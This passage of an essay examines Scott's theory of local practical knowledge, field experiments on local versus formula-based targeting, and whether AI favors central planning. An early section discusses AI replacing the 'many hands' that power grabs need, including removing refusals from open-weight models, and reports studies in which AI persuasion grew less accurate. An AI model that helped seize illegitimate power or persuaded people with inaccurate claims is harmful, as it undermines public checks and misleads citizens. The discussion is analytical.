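Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes stopped them by refusing. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier in China, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Whether refusal works depends on how many people refuse and how easily the ruler can replace them.

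An AI system could replace the people who might refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious soldier or official might. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always required, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it. If Claude finds itself persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect manipulation.

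The comparison with soldiers is weaker in one respect. Soldiers each have their own conscience, so a ruler cannot be sure how many will obey, whereas copies of one model have had the same training and will probably all refuse or all comply. This could make the copies' refusal stronger than any mutiny, but it could also mean that one successful deception, or one change in training, makes them all comply. A ruler might also use another company's model, or remove the refusals from one whose weights anyone can download.

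This safeguard would also do little about most of the failures Scott describes. The plans for Brasília came from an elected president, and a housing agency that adopts a poor allocation rule is using powers it legitimately holds. Claude would have no reason to refuse such work as an illegitimate use of power. It could still warn the agency, as opponents might, that the rule looked likely to fail.

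### Persuading people not to object

AI systems can also weaken opposition by changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it in how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

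A second study, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested conversations about real elections. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

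In both studies, people had agreed to take part and heard from one model at a time. In a real campaign, many people would ignore the chatbot or hear the other side from someone else, so the effects would probably be smaller. But the models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

Sound arguments can help a correct but unpopular recommendation win support, but a model skilled in argument can also win approval for a bad plan. Suppose the housing agency's model explains its new rule to caseworkers, and their support rises from 40 to 70 percent. The increase shows that the model argues well, but an equally persuasive model would have raised support for a bad rule by a similar amount. The agency would learn more by recording the caseworkers' objections before the model answers them, and by letting an opponent of the rule reply.

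### Help for people who object

The same skill can help people fight decisions. Many never try, because an appeal takes time and a command of official language. The health research organization KFF found that Americans insured through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of the claims denied in 2023. Insurers reversed their decisions in 44 percent of those appeals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, but many others must have given up on claims they could have won.

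Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin analyzed more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that handles disputes with banks and lenders. Consumers began using language models to write their complaints soon after ChatGPT appeared, and companies were more likely to offer relief to those who did. These consumers may have been more determined to begin with, so the researchers also ran experiments, in which the models made complaints clearer and more persuasive and raised the chance of relief.

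When complaints take little effort to write, an agency can no longer judge how strongly people feel by how many of them write. This problem is older than language models. When the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An agency that expects fakes may start to ignore real objections, much as Chinese leaders ignored real reports of hunger because some earlier reports had been false.

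Individual appeals also leave the rule in place. If a hundred applicants each persuade the housing agency to reverse a decision, the next applicant still faces the same software. The agency finds out that its rule is at fault only if somebody reads the appeals together. A language model could do much of that reading and publish the most common objections where a newspaper or city council would see them.

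## Why plans fail without local practical knowledge

Scott argues that plans fail because planners begin without the practical knowledge they need, which he calls mētis, and often overrule or drive away the people who have it. He supports this mostly with stories. Economists and political scientists have since measured the value of local knowledge in a few tasks, and their results are more mixed than his stories suggest.

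### Planting corn by the oak leaves

Scott begins with Squanto, a Native American who is said to have told European settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Oak leaves open as the ground and air warm up, so farmers who follow this rule plant later in a late spring or on a cold hillside. A farmer's almanac might give a date, such as May 20. No single date suits both southern Connecticut and Vermont, and a publisher who fears blame for a ruined crop will choose a late one, which wastes part of the growing season. Scott suspects that Squanto's people also watched other signs, such as the first mayflies and the return of the blackbirds, and waited if the signs conflicted.

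Science can express the same kind of knowledge. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet worked out that lilacs in Brussels bloom when the squares of the mean daily temperatures T since the last frost reach a fixed total:

T₁² + T₂² + … + Tₙ² = 4,264

Scott thinks the formula is probably accurate but hardly practical. Farmers using a similar formula for corn would need a thermometer and daily records to learn what they could see by looking at the oak leaves.

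Mētis is knowledge that comes from practice and belongs to a particular place or task. People who have it care whether a method works, and may not know why it does. The Greeks contrasted it with *techne*, technical knowledge that explicit rules can fully express, and *episteme*, theoretical knowledge such as geometry. Scott treats these two as much alike, since both hold everywhere, a student can learn them from a book, and a stranger can check them step by step.

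Ships need both general and local knowledge. A captain can cross any ocean using general rules of navigation, but usually hands over at the entrance to a large port to a local pilot who knows its sandbars, currents and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be useless in the next port. Scott adds that a company insuring a whole fleet can rely on average accident rates, while the captain cares about one voyage. The housing agency in Los Angeles is like the insurer, because its model could be right on average and still be wrong about the applicant a caseworker is talking to.

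### Why people cannot simply write it down

Several thinkers had described parts of this idea before Scott, and they saw different obstacles. For Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, the obstacle was that skilled people often cannot say what they are doing. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he described the rule a cyclist follows to stay upright. When the bicycle tips, the rider steers into a curve. In modern notation, for a tilt θ, a speed v and the acceleration of gravity g, the curve needed is

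curvature = g tan θ / v²

A cyclist riding twice as fast needs to turn with only a quarter of the curvature to keep their balance. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not help a beginner, who could not calculate fast enough to use it. Polanyi called cyclists' knowledge of how to balance *tacit*, and later summed up the idea by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

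Patient observers can sometimes work out the rule behind an expert's tacit knowledge. Scott retells a story from medical training about a physician of around 1900 who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis but could not explain how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks and eventually realized that he was unconsciously noticing a slight tremor of the eyes, which then became a symptom that any doctor could look for. The story, which may have been embellished, also supports Scott's claim that long experience came first.

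The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that a cookbook contains only the small part of a cook's knowledge that can be put into sentences. He called its rules "mere abridgements of the activity itself" and believed a cook needs further skill to apply them. Scott's example is the instruction in a Chinese recipe to heat the oil until it is almost smoking, which helps only someone who has already let oil smoke. Scott compares the rules of a craft to grammar, which people worked out from speech and don't need to study before learning to talk.

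Friedrich Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge mostly concerns facts that are easy to state. His examples in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) include an idle machine and a surplus stock of goods. Such facts soon go out of date, but prices respond to them quickly. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why tin is scarce.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Faster reporting would help with Hayek's scattered facts, which is why some economists now model whether AI strengthens the case for central control. Passing on tacit skill requires close observation or apprenticeship, and Oakeshott's argument implies leaving the decision to an experienced person. A caseworker in Los Angeles could record on a form that one landlord evicts tenants over minor noise, but she might struggle to explain why she thinks an applicant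 who says he is coping is close to collapse. Scott calls both kinds of knowledge mētis, which makes his theory harder to test because almost any missing information can count as a lack of mētis.

### A potato for an average field

Scott's most detailed comparison of a planner's knowledge with a farmer's comes from Jan Douwe van der Ploeg, a Dutch sociologist who studied potato growing in the Andes. A typical farmer there works twelve to fifteen separate plots that differ in altitude, soil, slope and exposure to wind. Some plots hold one variety of potato and others up to ten, sometimes in the same row. The farmer starts with the plot and looks for potatoes that will do well in it. Neighbors exchange new varieties and compare results, and a promising one takes at least five or six years to come into wide use.

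Professional breeders worked in the opposite order. They defined an ideal potato, mainly by its yield, bred it, and then grew it on trial plots to find out which conditions it needed. To get the promised yield, farmers had to recreate those conditions with purchased fertilizer and pesticide, applied at the right times, and usually with irrigation. Van der Ploeg found that the new potato usually failed within three or four years.

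The trial plot left out the variation within a real field. To test a field's soil, researchers usually mix samples from several parts of it and analyze the mixture. Suppose half of a field needs 100 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare and the other half needs none. A recommendation based on the mixture would be 50 kilograms per hectare, which is wrong for both halves.

A research station also supplies everything a plant needs on time, which a poor farm often cannot do. Suppose the new potato needs five things to go right, such as mild weather and fertilizer arriving on time, and a farm gets each of them in nine years out of ten. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five in the same year is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. So the potato could do well at the station nearly every year but do poorly on the farm in about four years out of ten.

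The researchers' measure of success also left out much of what farmers wanted. Researchers usually aim for the largest crop at the lowest cost. A family close to hunger may prefer a smaller but more reliable harvest, or a crop it can eat if the market price collapses. Another family may be short of workers in the weeks when the new crop needs weeding. In Sierra Leone, some Mende farmers ignored textbook advice and grew rice with long bristles. The bristles added chaff, but they also discouraged birds from eating the rice, a benefit that a trial under nets would have missed.

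Scott says most Andean farmers planted some of the new potatoes but didn't follow the instructions. They planted them where it suited them, mixed them with other varieties and used dung instead of the standard fertilizer. Researchers learned little from these thousands of small experiments, because each result applied to a particular field.

Scott relies on one researcher here and gives no yields, so the example shows how a trial can mislead but is weaker evidence of how often this happens. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly raised harvests in the irrigated plains of Asia, where fields were much more like the trial plots. This is consistent with Scott's view that explicit rules work best where conditions are uniform. He admits that farmers can draw false conclusions because they test their ideas without proper controls, and that they cannot see what only a laboratory can detect.

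### How practical knowledge changes and disappears

Scott avoids calling practical knowledge "traditional" because the word suggests that it does not change. In the mid-nineteenth century, European explorers found West Africans growing maize, an American plant, as their main food. They had probably grown it for no more than two generations, yet they already had rituals and myths about a maize spirit. In Scott's view, practical knowledge changes quickly because no central authority has to approve a new technique. A farmer who sees that a neighbor's method works can copy it.

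Practitioners discovered the principle of smallpox inoculation through trial and error, but it took a deliberate test to establish a safer method. Long before anyone understood the disease, people in India, China and the Middle East deliberately infected the healthy with material from mild cases. This killed 1 to 3 percent of them, far fewer than an epidemic would have. Edward Jenner later tested a girl's claim that cowpox had protected her from smallpox. By Scott's figures, the vaccine Jenner developed killed only about one person in a thousand.

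In the Malaysian village where Scott did his fieldwork, red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa knew that small black ants were their enemies and that black-ant queens would lay eggs in the curled leaves of a local palm. He placed dry leaves near the black ants, waited until they were full of eggs and moved them to the tree. The black ants beat the red ants and left the mangoes alone. Such knowledge survives where people watch the same place for a lifetime and talk to one another about it. It is also shared unequally, since guilds, families and men as a group have often kept useful skills to themselves.

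Many of these skills disappear because people find something easier. Few people who can afford a washing machine miss washing clothes on a river stone, and Scott does not doubt that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if the shop had sold one.

Scott also describes the deliberate destruction of practical knowledge. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", wanted managers to collect what workers knew, turn it into rules and do all the planning themselves. Scott follows the economist Stephen Marglin, who argued that owners wanted control as well as efficiency. If skilled weavers produce $100 worth of cloth and the owner can keep only $20, he will prefer a factory that produces $90 worth and lets him keep $30. Employers may therefore replace a skill with a rule that works less well. An agency could have a similar motive for ending caseworkers' discretion,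 though it could also have a better one, such as treating applicants equally.

Scott is less reliable at predicting which skills cannot be automated. He cites an early attempt to run machine tools by numerical instructions as a failure, quoting an operator who said that all the machine could do automatically was "produce scrap". Computer-controlled machine tools later became standard in factories worldwide. People still set them up and correct them, but the machines do much of the work that Scott thought required a machinist's hands-on skill.

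### The dispute over Hayek

The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, charged Scott with repeating Hayek without properly admitting it. DeLong calls himself a social democrat and rejects much of what Hayek believed, but he thinks Hayek and Ludwig von Mises had already won this argument in their debates with socialist economists before the Second World War. He counted six references to Hayek and none to Mises in the index of Scott's book, and found that Scott never cites Hayek's 1945 essay on knowledge. He suspects Scott feared being taken for a free-market libertarian.

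Scott had already argued in his book that capitalism simplifies as much as the state does. In his 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, he added that the profit motive produces, if anything, more extreme tunnel vision than the early German foresters had. One of his examples is contract chicken farming. A company supplies the chicks and dictates the building, the feed and the timetable, so that one inspector with a checklist can supervise a hundred farms. The farmers own the buildings and bear much of the risk, but have little more control over their day than assembly-line workers.

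DeLong finds this unpersuasive. He argues that people buy tasteless, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that modern companies are full of skilled workers, from airline pilots to cashiers who scan items with a flick of the wrist. Companies that try to eliminate practical skill usually fail, he says, and lose business to competitors that value it. Henry Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, sides with Scott, though he wishes Scott had developed his disagreement with Hayek more fully. In a passage that Cato Unbound reprinted, Farrell points out that long-distance trade depends on standard grades. Because the price of a grade doesn't reflect differences within it, producers have little reason to preserve those differences.

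DeLong is right that Hayek made the argument about scattered facts first and that Scott should have discussed it properly. The criticism applies less well to what Scott writes about skill, where he credits the concept of mētis to Marcel Detienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant, two French scholars of ancient Greece, and quotes Oakeshott on why rules fall short of practice. Hayek's remedy, market prices, is also of little use to a housing agency. The agency gives apartments to people who cannot pay for them, so it can't use prices to find out who needs one most. It has to ask people who know the applicants, or let those people decide.

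### Who is poor? An experiment in Indonesia

Scott's stories nearly always favor the local practitioner. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, the economist Paul Seabright responds with a story about vineyard owners who trusted textbook knowledge and became rich. He says nobody ever expects the owners to succeed, because people enjoy seeing experts humbled, except when they need experts themselves, such as when their children are ill or they have to fly. Another story on either side would settle little. A fair test would compare similar places that do the same job in different ways.

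*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports such a test, run with the Indonesian government. The government gave poor households in 640 villages or neighborhoods, averaging 54 households each, a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The researchers randomly assigned each place a method for choosing the recipients.

In about a third of the villages, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as the type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and used formulas to predict how much its members consumed. The formulas explained about half of the variation in consumption. In another third, residents ranked the households at a meeting. A facilitator stretched a string across the room, labeled one end "poorest" and the other "most well-off", and asked the residents where to hang a card for each household. In the remaining villages, residents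 ranked the households at a meeting, and officials then applied the formulas to those ranked poorest.

The researchers had surveyed a sample of households beforehand. They counted an error whenever a household living on less than about $2 a day did not get the payment or a better-off one did.

| | Formula | Village meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% |
| Agreement with actual consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
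| Agreement with neighbors' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Complaints in the village comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Agreement here means rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put households in the same order and 0 when the lists are unrelated. The formula did slightly better than the meetings by the government's own standard, although the gap of three percentage points is only weakly significant. Both methods left out about half of the poor. The meetings did no worse than the formula among the very poorest, and in simulations of a larger program, there was no significant difference between the two methods in the program's effect on poverty.

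The villagers' rankings contained information about consumption that the 49 facts had missed. They also reflected a different idea of poverty, which gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. The villagers ranked a widow's household as poorer than a typical household with the same consumption. Ignorance was therefore not the main reason their choices differed, and on this view some of the meetings' "errors" were disagreements about what the money was for. The housing agency has the same problem when it scores its caseworkers against a model's target. A caseworker who houses a sick man before someone more likely to stay housed has made a mistake only if staying housed is the right goal.

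Alatas and colleagues also looked for favoritism. In half of the villages that held meetings, only local leaders could attend, which made no difference to the error rate. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive the $3 payment when a village meeting chose the recipients than when the formula did. This is reassuring, but $3 is a small temptation. Indonesia's national program paid about $10 a month, and an apartment in Los Angeles is worth far more.

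Villagers also got tired during the meetings, which lasted an hour and forty minutes on average. The researchers shuffled the order of the cards, and the error rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the first households discussed than for those in the second half. Local knowledge is of limited use if nobody has the time or patience to apply it, and a caseworker with too many clients presumably has the same difficulty.

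### How much neighbors know

In *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (2021), Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer compared similar methods in a cash program in Niger and found more reasons for caution. The formula was better at finding households with low consumption. Manipulation and gaps in members' knowledge distorted the local committees' choices, though comparing the lists of several committees reduced both problems. Residents slightly preferred the formulas, so meetings do not always produce the satisfaction they did in Indonesia.

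What neighbors know also depends on whom they talk to. Using the Indonesian data, *Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information* (2016) found that meetings worked better in villages whose social ties spread news better. Someone sleeping in a Los Angeles shelter may have no neighbors who know them well. Their caseworker may know them best, but she has probably never met most of the other applicants, so she can describe her client's need much more reliably than she can rank it against other people's.

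Sometimes the best-informed person is the applicant. *Targeting the poor*, a later report by much of the same team (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues), studied self-targeting, in which people who think they qualify have to come forward. Self-targeting reached poorer recipients than the formula did and cost less to administer. Community targeting did less well. Self-targeting uses private knowledge without asking anyone to report on a neighbor, because people with enough money often don't think a small benefit is worth the trouble of applying. It would do little to sort applicants for a free apartment, which nearly everyone would request, and a demanding application could exclude people too ill to complete it.

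### Tax collectors in Congo

*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) tested local knowledge in a task with a clearer measure of success. In 2018 the provincial government collected a property tax in Kananga, a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most owners owed about $2 or $9 a year, depending on the building. The government randomly assigned the city's 356 neighborhoods to different types of collector. In some, state agents went from door to door. In others, the collectors were *city chiefs*, local notables whom community elders choose to settle disputes and organize repairs. Both groups followed the same rules and earned the same rates of pay.

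About 9.5 percent of owners paid where chiefs collected, compared with 6.3 percent where state agents did, and chiefs brought in 44 percent more revenue. That is a large improvement, but more than nine in ten owners still paid nothing.

The evidence suggests that chiefs did better because of what they knew, rather than because people trusted or feared them. While registering properties, all collectors had to visit every house in order, and at that stage the chiefs collected no more than the agents. They collected more only later, when they could choose which houses to revisit. In choosing, they relied less on how expensive a house looked and more on things that are hard to see from the street, such as whether the owner had cash and thought well of the government.

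In another group of neighborhoods, state agents did the collecting, but first spent half a day with the chief, who went through the property list line by line and said who was able and willing to pay. Payment was 2.2 percentage points higher than where agents worked alone, compared with 3.2 points higher where chiefs did the collecting themselves. So the agents gained about two-thirds of the chiefs' advantage from these conversations. This is evidence against any strong claim that local knowledge can't be passed on, though knowing who has cash is more like Hayek's scattered facts than like knowing how to ride a bicycle. The remaining third may be knowledge that the chiefs could not express, or could not fit into half a day.

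Households were also about 2 percentage points more likely to pay a bribe where chiefs, rather than agents, collected taxes. But the chiefs assessed properties more accurately and more often exempted elderly and disabled people, as the law required. Balán and colleagues calculate that a government should still prefer chiefs unless it considers a dollar of bribes at least fifteen times as bad as a dollar of revenue is good. That calculation leaves out what could happen if chiefs kept the job for decades. In Cato Unbound, DeLong noted that great landlords in the late Roman Empire used the emperor's soldiers to bully their tenants, partly because the emperor could not see what was happening on their estates. A central authority that relies on local people for information may be unable to tell when they abuse their position, or when the custom they defend is unjust.

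### When field staff need discretion

In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig compiled ratings of more than 14,000 aid projects run by nine international agencies to study which kinds of work benefit most from local judgment. Some agencies let field staff change a project as they learned more, while others required them to meet targets set at headquarters. In unpredictable countries, such as those recovering from war, results declined much more at the tightly controlled agencies. Discretion also mattered more for work that is hard to verify from a distance, such as helping a ministry run better. It offered little advantage for building a road, which an inspector can see and measure.

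Honig could not assign projects to agencies at random, and the ratings mostly come from the agencies themselves, which may grade differently. He reduced this problem by comparing each agency's results across countries. He also compared British projects with more tightly controlled American ones in Liberia and South Africa, where he could trace how staff made decisions. The pattern fits Scott's account of the Andes, where a standard method did worst in the most varied conditions.

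These studies support a narrower claim than Scott's. Local knowledge improved tax collection by about three percentage points in Kananga, made no clear difference to poverty in Indonesia, and seems to matter most in aid work that is unpredictable and hard to measure. None of them involved a plan that destroyed a way of life, so they cannot show how much a lack of local knowledge contributed to the disasters in his book.

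Housing homeless people resembles the road in some ways and the ministry in others. An agency can easily verify whether a tenant is still in the apartment after a year, but not whether the tenant's life is better. The agency could use the design from Kananga. The model alone would choose tenants for some vacancies, caseworkers would choose for others, and for the rest a caseworker would review the model's list and add what she knew before anyone decided. After a year, the agency could compare who was still housed and who had complained, and check for signs that caseworkers had favored their friends.

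## Whether AI can supply the local knowledge that planners lacked

A housing agency has good reason to leave decisions to its caseworkers as long as they know things it doesn't. If an AI system could learn those things from records, conversations and the caseworkers' past choices, much of Scott's explanation of failed plans would no longer apply to the agency. How much the system would have to learn depends on how far the caseworkers' aims differ from the agency's, and on whether the system makes mistakes of its own.

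### When a center should decide

Suppose an agency has to settle how many weeks of support visits new tenants get in each district. The best number varies across districts, with variance V. The agency's data explain a share R of that variance, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). The agency may also make an error of c weeks in every district, for instance because its model undervalues support. Local staff know the best number for their own district but choose one that is b weeks off, perhaps because they prefer visits to paperwork. If the harm grows with the square of the distance from the best number, the average losses are

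center's loss = (1 − R)V + c²

local loss = b²

The figures in this table are invented, with V = 100 and b = 6.

| | Center's loss | Local loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data (R = 0.4), no shared error | 60 | 36 |
| Good data (R = 0.8), no shared error | 20 | 36 |
| Good data (R = 0.8), shared error of 5 weeks | 45 | 36 |

With better data, a clear case for local choice becomes a clear case for central choice, but a modest error repeated everywhere reverses this. The center does better only if R is greater than 1 − (b² − c²)/V. This threshold is 0.64 with no shared error (c = 0) and 0.89 with a shared error of five weeks (c = 5). If c is at least as large as b, the center cannot do better, however much it knows about local differences.

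The comparison of (1 − R)V with b² follows a standard result in economics. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a manager should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate, rather than ask for advice and then decide, unless their aims differ a lot relative to the manager's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control, since a subordinate with different aims will slant the advice. Such models usually assume that the manager makes no systematic mistake, so c is an addition to them.

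Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the manager worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. In this kind of model, however, the manager knows how far the subordinate's aims differ from hers. A supervisor of an AI system does not know this, so the finding does not support letting a well-informed AI system decide without a veto.

The simple model overrates local staff, because it assumes they never misjudge their own district. It also leaves out coordination. Two shelters that each decide sensibly can still promise the same apartment to different people. In *Coordination and Organization Design*, Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021) built a model in which the center's loss has the same form, (1 − q)σ², where q is the chance that headquarters learns about a local change and σ² is the variance of such changes. More local change favors local control when departments have little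 need to coordinate, but when they need to coordinate closely it favors the center, which can tell everyone about an adjustment at once.

They tested this on department managers in twelve large Tokyo stores of one retail company, counting how many of fifteen possible tasks each manager's job included. Managers who faced unpredictable demand had more tasks where the need for coordination was moderate and fewer where it was high. This shows how one company divides authority, which may not be the best way. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (*When Does Coordination Require Centralization*, 2008) had earlier shown that local control can work better than central control even when coordination matters a lot, because division managers then communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters. A housing agency could reasonably keep one central list of vacancies and still let caseworkers judge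 who needs what.

### How AI could favor the center

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will shift many decisions toward the center by raising R in the simple model. Their own model is about ownership. For example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. The three later bargain over the profits, and a manager's share depends partly on what she could earn without the others. She therefore has more reason to make the effort if she owns her café.

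Two numbers determine the result. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value that she could get on her own, compared with working alongside headquarters, and it runs from 0 to 1. Most of a manager's incentive is the same whoever owns the cafés. The part that differs is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Headquarters' own incentive is always at least as strong when it owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore certainly produces more value if

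λ > 1 + 3α

This is their Proposition 1. If a manager could get 20 percent of the value on her own, central ownership is better when running the cafés together makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It may also be better when the multiple is lower.

Proposition 2 covers knowledge that the manager cannot hand over, and formalizes Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. If a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café while bargaining with the first manager. The coordination gain disappears from the bargaining, but the managers have still lost their independence and some of their reason to work hard, so local ownership is always better in this case.

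AI changes this if it can turn the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens: software makes old paper records searchable, models learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and models find patterns that no person had noticed. Once the knowledge can be transferred, Proposition 1 applies again.

AI also lets headquarters handle more information. For N similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

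λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can track 50 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can track all 100.

Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a store manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

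Most of this happened before language models existed, so it shows at best that central control has tended to grow as computing has become cheaper. Large chains also gained from bulk buying and cheap suburban land. A cookie store is an easy case because the recipe is the same everywhere and the till records every sale, while nothing comparable records whether a formerly homeless tenant is lonely.

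Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. Models do worse on rare cases and on people with unusual tastes, and people may want a human judge or doctor. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, which seems right for rare cases, but a preference for a human judge may not weaken just because AI improves. They also warn that economic centralization can concentrate political power, a risk that their condition for central ownership does not include.

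### Knowledge can also flow outward

The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a typical franchise, a manual already sets out the local routine, while the head office holds the skills that are hardest to copy, such as marketing and managing suppliers. If AI makes those skills transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan stock as well as a chain does, and would have less need to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI could have this effect, though they think strong gains from coordination would still favor centralization.

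Research on tacit knowledge supports both sides. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes how a model can study experts' decisions, work out the knowledge behind them and write it as steps that a novice can follow. Doctors once had to watch a colleague for weeks before they could explain that colleague's skill at spotting syphilis. If a model can do this work quickly, Scott's claim that practical knowledge is hard to write down becomes less important, at least for skills that involve recorded decisions.

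The housing agency could use such a method on its best caseworkers. It could then build their judgment into central software and end everyone's discretion, or give the written steps to new caseworkers and let them decide. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by about 15 percent on average and by more for inexperienced ones, apparently because it passed on what the best agents did. The agents remained free to ignore its suggestions. The same kind of technology could have replaced their judgment, so the agency's choice between the two uses is about who has the authority to decide cases.

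Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. But a caseworker with access to a good model may still lack permission to act on its advice. Wide use may not produce independent decisions either. The economist Daron Acemoglu warned in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model.

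Acemoglu adds that lack of information was not the only problem with central planning. Stalin knew enough about Ukraine's harvests to take as much grain as possible in the early 1930s, and about five million people died. In terms of the simple model, R was high, but the center did not want what was best for the villages. A system that supplied every missing fact would have made Stalin more effective at taking grain.

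### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Hopes that computers could rescue central planning are older than AI. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* reports that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the Soviet economy. The Polish economist Oskar Lange later suggested that a computer could solve the market's equations in under half a second. The Soviet government balked at the cost of Glushkov's network and never built it.

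The essay argues that such a network would have failed anyway, because much of the knowledge an economy needs does not exist until people act. In 1979 Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People discovered they wanted one after they could buy it, so no survey could have recorded this preference beforehand.

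Preferences for ordinary things can depend on circumstances in the same way. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who cannot say what she would pay for a can of sparkling water when asked without any context. She finds out at an airport, where the can costs $1.99 and the water fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day, when a café charges $1.49.

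Davidson also explains why Walmart's success does not show that anyone could plan a whole economy. A company can plan internally because it buys and sells in outside markets and can use their prices to judge whether its plans are worth the cost. A single planner who owned everything would have no such prices.

The Walkman is weak evidence for local decision-making, because Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled nearly everyone in it. The important thing was that he could try the idea and customers could refuse it. A central agency can run trials too. For example, it could offer tenants two kinds of apartment, see which they take and change its plans. It would fail to learn only if people could not turn down what it offered, or if it ignored their refusals.

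Another of the essay's examples is less convincing now that language models can easily suggest uses for things already in the kitchen. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made for less than a dollar. The economist Israel Kirzner told this story to show that knowing the facts is different from noticing what to do with them. The essay argues that this alertness is hard to program.

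Davidson goes further, saying that AI draws only on the past and cannot generalize beyond its training data. Models have since solved long-standing mathematical problems, so that claim no longer stands. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, makes a better version of the objection in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 essay on why it builds models that customers can reshape. The company accepts that intelligence alone is enough in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. But a shopkeeper rearranging her shelves has several goals at once, changes them as she goes and reacts to things that nobody records. On this view, a model could be far more intelligent than she is and still lack her knowledge.

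The company sells tools for customizing models, so it profits if people believe this. The argument is still sound if the shopkeeper's knowledge stays unrecorded, but cameras, sales data and a model that talks to her every day would record more of it. How fast the remaining knowledge changes would then matter more than how much of it there is. A planner with month-old information may understand a trade that changes slowly but be badly informed about one that changes quickly.

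Experiments have not settled the dispute. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated economy, but its planners and firms work with a fixed set of techniques. The paper suggests a better test, in which both would look for new techniques, make irreversible investments and learn from their failures. Until someone runs that test, simulations can only compare how well the two approaches use existing knowledge.

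### Neither rules nor practice

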